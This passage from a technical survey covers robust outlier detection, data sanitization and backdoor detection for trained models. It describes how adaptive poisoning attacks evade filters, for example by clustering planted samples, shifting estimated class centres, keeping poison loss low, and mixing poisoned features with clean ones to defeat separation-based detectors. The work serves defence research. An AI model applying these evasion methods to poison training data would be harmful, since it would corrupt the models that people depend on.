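The basic filter handles one direction at a time. If an adversary spreads the outliers over many perpendicular directions, the filter may need as many as d rounds in d dimensions. A detector that scores points only along the direction of greatest variance could miss most of these outliers.

Dong and colleagues address this with quantum entropy scoring, which considers many directions together. From the covariance matrix Σ of the whitened data, the method computes a matrix of weights

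U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ)

where exp is the matrix exponential, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and α is a constant. It then gives each point x the score (x − mean)ᵀU(x − mean). This is a weighted sum of the point's squared distances along the main directions of the data, with more weight on directions that have more variance. The name comes from physics, because U also solves an optimisation problem that involves the entropy of a quantum state.

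At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score measures only the distance from the mean. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest variance. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4, after dividing Σ by its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 5, a direction with variance 5 gets a relative weight of 55, one with variance 4 gets 25, and an ordinary direction with variance 1 gets 2.2. The second suspicious direction therefore still has almost half the weight of the first.

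They tested the scores on synthetic data, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and images, with 20% outliers in the comparisons they plotted. They measured how often a random outlier scored higher than a random inlier. For a wide range of α, the new scores did better than both extremes on all three kinds of data. On synthetic data, their lead over scoring by a single direction grew as the outliers spread over more directions, and detectors based on the distances between neighbouring points did poorly. A filter that uses a modified version of the scores needs roughly (log d)² rounds instead of as many as d, so its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set.

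### From averages to trained models

Most engineers want to train a model, not just estimate an average, but training depends on averages too. For each example, the gradient describes how the model's parameters should change to reduce the error on that example. Training adjusts the parameters using the average gradient until that average is close to zero. Outliers can change the outcome only by shifting this average, so the filter can be applied to the gradients instead of the raw data.

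*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first released in 2018) turned this idea into a general method. Sever trains a model on all the data and computes each example's gradient at the resulting parameters. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average gradient along that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final parameters are nearly optimal for clean data, in the sense that the true average gradient there is at most about σ√ε, regardless of the number of dimensions.

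One experiment used a linear model to predict the drug activity of 4,084 chemical compounds, each described by 410 numbers. The researchers designed outliers to push the model towards predicting the same value for every compound and to evade the other detection methods. With 10% outliers, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, while the alternatives, which included RANSAC and removing the points with the largest errors or gradients, had errors of 1.51 to 2.33. Without planted outliers, the error was 1.23. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they deleted mostly good data and so gave the outliers more influence.

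In the other main experiment, the researchers trained a linear spam filter on 4,137 emails from Enron, with 5,116 features. With clean training data, the filter misclassified 3% of the test emails. The researchers then tried 96 settings of a poisoning attack. With 1% outliers, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, while the worst errors of the alternatives ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

With 3% outliers, however, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5% because of a form of masking. The poisoned model classified some of the planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever did not remove them. After Sever removed other outliers and retrained the model, the model misclassified these emails and their scores rose sharply. Sever had done only two rounds of removal. With a third, its error on the six attacks that had caused trouble was at most 7.4%.

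The researchers had the advantage of knowing the true contamination rate, which they used to set the number of examples to remove, and of having clean data, on which they tuned one setting of each model. In the drug experiment, they removed about twice as many points as they had planted. Both models were linear, though the theory also covers neural networks whose gradients meet its assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often has a few directions in which even clean gradients vary a lot, which breaks Sever's main assumption. Later work applied similar tests to the internal features of neural networks to look for backdoors.

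### When the contamination rate is unknown

Many robust estimators must be given an upper limit on ε. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the estimate is less accurate than it could be. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes a general way to avoid needing this limit, adapted from an older technique called Lepski's method.

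The engineer runs the estimator many times with different guesses for the outlier rate ε. Each guess β gives an estimate whose error is at most f(β) if β is at least the true rate. For every guess that high, the ball of radius f(β) around the estimate contains the true value, so all of these balls overlap. The engineer picks the smallest guess whose ball overlaps the balls of all larger guesses.

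For simplicity, this argument assumes that the true rate ε is one of the guesses. The chosen guess cannot be larger than ε, because ε passes the same test. The chosen ball therefore has a radius of at most f(ε), and it overlaps the ball for ε. The true value is at most three steps of length f(ε) from the chosen ball's centre, so the error is at most three times the bound for a known ε. A variant that looks for a point common to all the balls lowers the factor to two, and Jain and his co-authors prove that no method of this kind can do better. The extra computation is modest, since fewer than 70 runs cover every rate from 50% down to 0.1% in steps of a factor of 1.1.

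Several estimators use the same idea or avoid needing ε in another way. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applies Lepski's method to a reweighted average and also loses a factor of three. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) presents an algorithm that doesn't take ε as an input and still achieves the best possible rate. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) uses Lepski's method against a weaker adversary, who can only shift the means of the contaminated samples. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026), Ng, Berrett and Yu adapt Lepski's method to private data spread over several servers. Repeated runs would leak private information, so they compute each estimate once and reuse it.

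If ε is unknown, we need to know the spread of the clean data. Jain and his co-authors give an example in which nine-tenths of the values are 0 and the rest are all another number, such as 21. The clean data could be constant, with a mean of 0 and every 21 an outlier, or all the data could be clean, with a mean of 2.1 and the 21s as rare valid examples. Replacing 21 with a larger number increases the possible error, which has no limit.

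Even when the spread is known, an engineer who doesn't know ε cannot say how good the estimate is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study bell-curve data with an unknown contamination rate of at most 5%. The estimate itself can be about as accurate as if ε were known, with an error of order √(d/n) + ε. But a region that reliably contains the true mean must have a width of order

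1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

With four million points in 10,000 dimensions and no outliers, √(d/n) is 0.05, while the first term of the width is 0.41. Halving that term would take about 250 trillion points. The region has to be this wide because the engineer cannot rule out contaminated data that has a different mean but looks almost the same as the clean data.

### What efficient algorithms may never reach

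The best possible methods are sometimes too slow to use, and researchers have looked for evidence that no fast method can match them. Much of this evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, each with some margin of error, and never individual samples. Many common methods can work this way. A smaller margin of error requires more samples, so a proof that every such algorithm needs either an enormous number of averages or a tiny margin suggests that the problem is hard in practice. Such a proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of a different kind.

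Diakonikolas and Kane report one such barrier to estimating the mean of bell-curve data. Under strong contamination, efficient algorithms achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε). No statistical query algorithm can improve on this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A slow algorithm can reach an error of order ε. The gap between these errors is small, but work from 2025 and 2026 found much larger gaps, including in problems with weaker adversaries.

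Diakonikolas and colleagues show that shrinking the wide confidence regions to a width of about 1/√m requires either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to m. They also give an algorithm that nearly matches this lower bound.

Another case involves an adversary who can only hide data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, let each sample go missing with a probability of up to ε that depends on its value. With enough data it is possible to estimate the mean as accurately as one likes, even if more than half of the samples are missing. For an error of δ, define

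k = (log(1/(1 − ε)) / δ)²

Ignoring constants in the exponent, the hidden samples add about eᵏ to the number of samples needed in principle, while efficient statistical query algorithms need about dᵏ samples in d dimensions. With half the samples at risk and a target error of 0.25, k is about 7.7. In 100 dimensions, eᵏ is then a few thousand and dᵏ is more than 10¹⁵.

Regression has similar gaps. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers data in which a fraction α of the responses are exactly right and the errors in the rest do not depend on the inputs. In d dimensions, about d/α samples are enough in principle, but the best known efficient algorithms need about d/α². With 100 dimensions and 1% correct responses, 10,000 samples are enough in principle, while those algorithms need one million.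 Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues prove that efficient statistical query algorithms need at least about √d/α² samples, or 100,000 in this example, and conjecture that the true requirement is d/α².

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows errors in the responses to depend on the inputs but keeps the inputs clean. An estimator can then rely on the points with the largest inputs, where a given error in the response changes the estimated slope least. With a fixed contamination rate ε, the estimator's error shrinks towards zero as the data grows, which is impossible when the inputs are contaminated too. In one dimension, a median-based fit to the points with large inputs is enough to achieve this. But in many dimensions the estimator must search over all directions, and the paper gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm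 can get the error below a level proportional to ε, however much data there is.

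## Filtering the data before training, and attacks that adapt, 2017 to 2022

Security researchers mostly used data sanitization, a more direct method than those of the theorists behind the filter and Sever. They ran an anomaly detector over the training set, deleted whatever it flagged, and trained the model as usual. NIST (2025) credits Cretu and colleagues (2008) with the first such procedure for unlabelled data. Their procedure trained several models on different parts of the data and removed samples by majority vote.

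Filters of this kind stopped many early poisoning attacks, but those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. From 2017 on, researchers also tested filters against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind.

### Five ways to score a sample

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe sanitization as a procedure with four steps:

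1. Fit a detector to the whole training set, including any outliers.
2. For each class, set a threshold that a chosen fraction of the samples exceed.
3. Discard the samples above the threshold.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The circularity enters at the first two steps, because the outliers influence the detector and the threshold requires a guess at the contamination rate.

Koh and colleagues studied five detectors. Each gives a score to a sample x with label y, and each rests on a different assumption about bad samples:

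| Detector | Score | Assumption about bad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | They lie far from the average of their class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | They lie far out along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | A model trained on all the data fits them badly |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | They depart from the main directions of the data |
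| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | They are isolated |

Here μ_y is the average of all samples with label y, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits the sample. The columns of V are the few directions that account for at least 95% of the data's total squared length, so the SVD score is the length of the part of x that those directions leave out.

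The first two detectors use the same class centres but can disagree, because the distance score treats all features alike while the slab score uses only the direction that separates the classes. In a spam filter's training set, an email full of rare words unrelated to spam is far from its class centre, but its position along the line between the two centres may be ordinary.

### What the true class centres are worth

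Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much less effective a filter is when it has to learn from poisoned data. They combined the distance and slab filters and compared two versions. One used the true class centres, which no real defender would have, and the other estimated the centres from the poisoned training set.

The model was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. One data set, MNIST-1-7, had 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. The other, Dogfish, had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers from a neural network. The attacker knew the clean data and the defence, and could add up to 30 samples for every 100 clean ones, a contamination rate of up to 23%.

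| Data set | Highest error found, true centres | Upper bound for any attack, true centres | Error under attack, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 4% | 10% | 22% |

On MNIST-1-7, the circularity raised the error from 4% to 40%. Random guessing would give an error of about 50%, so the attack made the classifier nearly useless.

Planted samples can weaken a filter by shifting the centre it estimates. Suppose 100 clean samples of one class have their centre at 0, and the filter keeps everything within 10 units of the estimated centre. An attacker who puts every allowed sample into one of two equally large classes can add 60 to these 100. If all 60 lie at one point 16 units away, the estimated centre moves 6 units towards them, leaving them exactly 10 units from it, so they pass the filter. The filter now deletes clean samples more than 4 units out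 on the opposite side. The attack therefore causes both masking and swamping. In the experiments, the shifted centre also tilted the slab, which let through planted samples that the true slab would have excluded.

With fewer planted samples, the centre hardly moves. If the attacker adds 10 samples instead of 60 to the 100, the planted samples can lie at most 11 units away. Steinhardt and colleagues found that both image data sets were still safe when the attacker added no more than 5%, even with estimated centres.

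The upper bounds in the table cover every attack that the filter allows, including ones that nobody has invented. To see how this works, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any sample that could pass the filter. If the attacker adds 30 samples per 100 clean ones, this model's total loss, divided by the number of clean samples, is at most

0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08

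Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed 0.08 either, and its loss on the clean samples alone is no higher. Under the loss function SVMs use, every misclassified sample contributes at least 1, so the trained model misclassifies at most 8% of the clean samples. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the model that gives the lowest such bound.

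The bound is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the filter deletes no clean samples that matter much. Calculating it also requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to test a defence during design, using data sets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

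Even the true centres do not always help. The researchers also tested 25,000 positive and negative film reviews from IMDB, describing each review by which of 89,527 words it contained. An attack that added 3% poisoned data still raised the error from 12% to 23%. The two classes are poorly separated, and many of the words are irrelevant to the classification, which gives an attacker more freedom in composing samples without moving the class centres further apart.

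### Attacks that expect a filter

Koh and colleagues then attacked all five detectors. They trained linear SVMs on the IMDB reviews and on the Enron spam data that the Sever experiments also used. The attacker added 3% poisoned data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews. Each detector deleted 5% of each class, so it removed more samples than the attacker had added.

Despite the filters, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. About 30% of the Enron training emails are spam, so a classifier that labeled every email as legitimate would be wrong about 30% of the time on a similar mix. The same filters had defeated every earlier attack the researchers tried, including one that added mislabeled samples.

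The detectors failed for different reasons. The nearest-neighbour filter assumes that bad samples are isolated, which is usually true of random errors because they seldom land in the same place. An attacker can place planted samples close together, so that each has near neighbours and gets a low score even if the whole group lies far from the clean data. The filter scores samples one at a time, so it cannot detect that the group as a whole is suspicious. Clustering the samples need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class SVM, poison concentrated at just two distinct points can do as much damage as poison spread over many.

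The SVD filter fails because the planted samples affect which directions count as normal. A tight group of samples can add so much variance along one direction that the detector includes it in V, the main directions of the data, and the group no longer stands out. The filter for robust mean estimation flags such a direction as suspicious, but only because the engineer knows what variance clean data should have.

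The loss filter treats samples with a low loss as likely to be clean, but the model that computes the loss has already trained on the planted samples. If they have changed the model enough, it fits them well and fits some of the clean samples badly. Similarly, the largest residuals in Rousseeuw's regression test belonged to good points. Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose samples that do damage and still have a low loss under the poisoned model. Sever initially missed some planted emails for a similar reason.

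The distance and slab filters are harder to distort with only 3% of added data, because the class centres barely move. Their weakness is the assumption that a sample close enough to its centre can do little harm. A filter that keeps 95% of each class must have a loose threshold, because with thousands of features even typical clean samples lie far from the centre. Clean samples lie that far out because they deviate slightly in many features, but a planted sample could lie just as far out by deviating only in the few that matter most to the classifier. The slab filter limits deviation in only one direction.

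Koh and colleagues also tested regularization, a defence that keeps every sample. It penalises large parameters during training, which limits how much any single sample can change the model. They found that more regularization can make the model easier to attack, because the model is less able to fit the planted samples. A less regularized model may be able to fit a few odd samples while classifying the clean ones much as before. If a model can't fit them, the planted samples keep a high loss and continue to pull on the whole decision boundary.

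### How much the attacker was given

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training set, the filter, the training procedure and the test set. Few real attackers would know all of this. Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold up even against someone who does, and they show that strong attacks remain possible without the test set. Steinhardt and colleagues say that a determined attacker can often work out the details of a system from the outside. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but it does not show that an attacker with partial knowledge would do as much damage.

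The models were also linear, and the attacks of Koh and colleagues do not carry over easily to neural networks. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that an earlier attempt to lower neural networks' overall accuracy, rather than their accuracy on chosen inputs, reduced it by less than 1%. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, explain that many older methods depend on mathematical properties of simple models, or generate poisoned samples one by one, which is too slow for large networks. Some of the attacks by Koh and colleagues also need a badly performing model as a target. Researchers usually obtain one by training on many wrong labels, but neural networks seem to resist the effect of wrong labels.

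Lu and colleagues then built an attack on neural networks that generates tens of thousands of poisoned samples at once. They report that it is much more effective than earlier attacks and at least ten times faster. The limitation to linear models was therefore a weaker objection in 2022 than in 2018.

Results also depend heavily on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the best attacks on linear models with no filter, again adding 3% poisoned data. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. The four attacks did about equally well on each data set, so most of the variation came from the data.

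For normally distributed data, Suya and colleagues prove that a linear model can withstand any such attack if the classes are far apart, each class has a small spread, and the attacker can choose only from a small set of permitted samples. Low error on clean data does not by itself make a model robust. When they made the task easier by removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points.

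Sanitization then has a more modest purpose, which is to shrink the set of samples an attacker can use. On Enron, the attacks raised the error by 21 points with filters and by more than 30 without them. The two studies used different set-ups, but the comparison suggests that a filter can reduce the damage from an adaptive attack without stopping it.

Filters are more useful against attackers who don't know about them, and against ordinary mistakes. Koh and colleagues consider anomaly detectors well suited to independent errors, such as noise from a natural process, because these errors are not coordinated. NIST points out that when an attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, engineers can also usually detect it by monitoring standard performance measures, although by then they have already trained the model and perhaps deployed it.

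### The best subset is hard to find

A defender could search for the set of deletions that leaves the cleanest data, instead of scoring samples one at a time. The minimum covariance determinant method does this for clouds of points. In *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) asked whether an efficient algorithm could do the same for SVMs.

They studied the simplest case, the one-class SVM, which finds the plane that separates all the data from the origin by the widest margin. In the version with outliers, the defender may delete z of the n samples to make the margin as wide as possible. With 1,000 samples and 30 outliers, the defender has about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible choices.

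Ding and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, though nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a set is satisfied. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", to hold.

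The proof turns each variable into two points on opposite sides of the origin, one for "true" and one for "false". No plane can have both points on one side and the origin on the other, so the defender must delete at least one of them. After adding one extra pair to fix the orientation, Ding and colleagues allow exactly one deletion per pair, so the remaining points give an assignment of true and false. Each clause becomes another point, which leaves the margin unchanged if the assignment meets at least one of the clause's conditions and narrows it otherwise. Finding the widest margin would therefore show whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses.

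Finding an almost optimal margin is also hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within whatever percentage of the best margin is requested in time that grows polynomially with both the size of the data and the precision. But these results concern the worst case, so typical data sets may be easier. The robust estimators of 2016 avoid similar obstacles by assuming structure in the clean data and accepting some error.

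*LOSDD* (2022) addresses a weakness of one-class SVMs, which assume that the training data contains no outliers, even though outliers in it often determine the model's boundary. The method removes one sample at a time, briefly retrains the model and scores the removed sample against the rest. It only needs to do this for the samples that determine the boundary. Because one outlier can mask another, the method can delete the worst-scoring samples and repeat.

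### Filtering by density

Ding and colleagues also argued for using DBSCAN, a clustering method from 1996. It finds samples with more than a set number of neighbours within a distance r and groups those that are close together into clusters, along with any samples at their edges. To clean a training set, the defender runs DBSCAN on each class and keeps only the largest cluster. This removes a small, tight group of planted samples that would pass the nearest-neighbour filter, because the group forms its own cluster.

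This works perfectly under certain conditions, which Ding and colleagues spell out. The clean samples of a class must fill a single connected region with a smooth boundary, every planted sample must lie more than some distance δ outside that region, and there must be enough clean samples to leave no gaps. If the region has a width of Δ, the required number of samples grows at least as fast as

(Δ/δ)^ρ

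where ρ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which the samples vary. This can be much smaller than the number of features. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap δ, each additional intrinsic dimension multiplies the required number of samples by at least ten.

Ding and colleagues tested defences against one of Koh and colleagues' attacks and an older attack that changes labels. Under the first attack, on three real data sets with 4% to 10% poisoned data, DBSCAN preserved accuracy considerably better than the distance, slab, loss and nearest-neighbour filters. On synthetic data, the loss and nearest-neighbour filters had F1 scores below 0.1. The F1 score combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect detector, so these two filters missed most of the poison, deleted mostly clean samples, or both. Most defences became much less accurate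 as the intrinsic dimension rose.

Neither attack targeted DBSCAN, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attack. An attacker who placed samples inside or right next to the clean region would violate the theorem's main assumption. This defense, too, requires knowing the contamination rate. Since r is unknown in practice, Ding and colleagues adjust it until the largest cluster contains the expected number of clean samples, which depends on how many samples the attacker planted.

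### Sanitization in later work

Later researchers have generally accepted the results of Koh and colleagues as a limit on anomaly detection. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes anomaly detection's failures to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against poisoned samples that look statistically normal.

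Sanitization is nevertheless still used. NIST lists it among the standard mitigations, alongside training methods that limit the effect of bad samples. It credits Steinhardt and colleagues with proposing outlier detection as a way to sanitize data. It also warns that sanitization works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy. Developers of language models also filter their training text, though often for quality rather than security.

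*SAGE* (2026) classifies filters by the information they rely on, such as correct labels or a set of verified samples, and notes that some delete large amounts of clean data to remove the poison. The distance and slab filters rely on correct labels because they compute a separate centre for each class. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) extends the work on worst-case bounds to attackers who watch a model as it updates and adjust their poison in response.

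According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), sanitization is a dominant defence before training, and it now often examines a neural network's internal representations of the samples instead of the raw data.

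## Backdoor examples treated as outliers, from 2018

The attacks in the previous section lowered a model's overall accuracy, which an engineer can notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally on unaltered inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attacker pastes a small red square onto a small fraction of the training images and labels all of those images "dog". The trained model still recognises a photograph of a horse, but classifies it as a dog if someone adds the red square.

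A backdoor requires few images. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted 250 mislabelled images in one class at a time, and many of the resulting models misclassified about 90% or more of the test images that contained the trigger. The models were 92% to 93% accurate on ordinary test images, about the same as a model trained on clean data.

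The planted images don't have to look unusual either, since a trigger can be a single altered pixel. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak when they searched the raw pixels for these images, but they had more success searching inside the network. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer represents the image as a list of numbers, called features or activations. If a network has learned to rely on a red square, the features in its later layers should reflect the square strongly. Two teams published detectors based on this idea in 2018.

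### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network puts planted and genuine images in the same class for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but recognises a mislabelled stop sign by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. Their method looks for this difference:

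1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the samples by class, and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. This test requires an upper limit on the contamination rate. Another test measures how distinct the clusters are, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly.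 The most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster's samples. If the new network assigns most of them to another class, they were probably mislabelled. This test works only if the attacker changed the labels.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated planted from genuine images with an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found every planted sample among traffic signs and film reviews, with no false alarms. The attacks were fairly heavy, poisoning 10% to 33% of a class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work with 10% or less.

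### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues adapted the filter for robust mean estimation to a network's features. Their method runs once on each class:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, and take each sample's features from one of the later layers.
2. Score each sample as the filter does, by its squared distance from the class average along the direction v of greatest variance.
3. Delete the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is thought to have planted.
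4. Train a new network on what remains.

A proof gives a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Suppose the features of both groups have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and a fraction ε of the class is poisoned. Then it is enough for the two groups' averages to be at least

σ√(6/ε)

apart. At that distance the planted samples add so much variance that v must point roughly towards them. The required distance is 11 standard deviations when 5% of the class is poisoned and 24 when 1% is, so small attacks are harder to find.

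In the main experiments, the attacker planted 250 or 500 images in one class. The method usually missed ten or fewer of them. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250. That attack also had the weakest backdoor, which worked on 74% of triggered images. After retraining, the networks assigned triggered images to the attacker's class at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The method still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean data more varied. The earlier robust training methods they tried, which were designed against attacks on overall accuracy, did not reliably find the planted images.

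The deletions include many inliers. An engineer who expects 250 planted images in an unknown class would delete 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the data set. Losing them hardly changed the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code rather than images. The attacks it considers succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

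### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance may reflect natural differences between clean images, such as their backgrounds, in which case the planted images score no higher than the rest. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this is common. They planted pictures of trucks, each with one altered pixel, in the deer class. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were 500 planted images, but with 250 the attack still succeeded 88% of the time.

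With 125 planted images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with no defence and 83% of the time after the spectral defence. The defence had deleted genuine deer images (swamping) and left the planted truck images (masking). Activation clustering did no better.

SPECTRE corrects for the natural variation before it looks for outliers. It has three steps after training the first network:

1. Reduce each sample's features to a smaller number of dimensions, k.
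2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean features with a robust estimator, and use them to whiten all the data.
3. Compute quantum entropy scores, the outlier scores that Dong and colleagues developed, and delete the highest-scoring samples.

The first step is needed because each class has only 5,000 images, far too few for a robust estimate of the covariance of 4,096 features. No single value of k worked for every attack. If k is too small, the direction that exposes the planted images may be lost, and if it is too large, the clean features no longer resemble a bell curve. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the method for many values of k. For each one, they whiten the data using the samples that survived deletion and calculate the average score of all samples. They keep the k with the highest average, reasoning that planted samples stand out most when the surviving data is clean.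 They compare classes the same way to identify the one under attack.

The second step shows how much the circularity costs. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE without whitening, and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, which includes the planted images. The table gives the number of planted images each version removed when the attacker divided them among three different pixel triggers:

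| Planted images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |

The planted images inflate the ordinary covariance estimate in the direction that would expose them, so whitening shrinks that direction. A robust covariance estimate largely avoids this problem. Across the attacks tested, SPECTRE removed 98% of the planted images on average and 87% in the worst case. The backdoors tested after retraining worked less than 1% of the time.

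SPECTRE takes the contamination rate as an input, and the guarantee for its robust estimator assumes that the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Features learned from poisoned data

All three methods take their features from a network trained on the poisoned data. This kind of dependence only did harm in earlier sections, but here it also makes detection possible, because nothing in clean data would train a network to respond strongly to one odd pixel. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label.

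But the attacker also influences which features the network learns. Training rewards the network for giving the right label, but doesn't require it to place planted and genuine samples far apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that samples with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, do not separate well from genuine ones.

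Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to avoid their method without controlling the training process. Qi and co-authors found a way in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023). Their adaptive attacks modify only a few training samples and leave the features of poisoned and clean samples mixed together. The attacks bypassed the existing defences based on separation, the backdoors still worked most of the time, and accuracy on clean data hardly fell. Separation in feature space is common among attacks that were not designed to avoid it, but a backdoor can work without it. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) likewise reports that strong recent attacks easily break this separation.

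### A trigger as just another feature

One response is to look for features in which even adaptive attacks stand out. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that any such method can work in general. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data.

Their argument starts from robust statistics, where every guarantee depends on knowing something about the clean data, such as its variance. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. A defender may notice that all the images with a red square are labelled "dog", but data sets are full of links between a visible detail and a label, and most of them reflect the way the world is or how someone collected the pictures.

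To show that a trigger can look like an ordinary detail, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels unchanged, so every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat". Models trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats once someone added a hat. A model could learn the same association without an attacker if its training data included many real photographs of cats in hats. A detector that flagged the planted pictures would have to flag the genuine ones as well.

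In the other example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can change an ImageNet model's prediction to "tennis ball", even though no one planted images in the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this would count as a backdoor by most definitions. They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to an image makes a model more likely to predict "deer".

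The hats are the more convincing of the two examples, because a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, so the model's answer is partly right. The pasted hats don't look entirely natural, and Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that fooling a person would take more careful editing. But such editing would only strengthen their argument, because the hats would then show no sign of having been added.

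### Triggers that nobody planted

Other researchers have looked for natural triggers more systematically. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined publicly available networks trained on unpoisoned data and found natural counterparts to most known types of planted backdoor. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* describes a way to find everyday objects that already appear alongside other classes in datasets such as ImageNet. An attacker can turn these objects into triggers by relabeling the right pictures, without editing any image.

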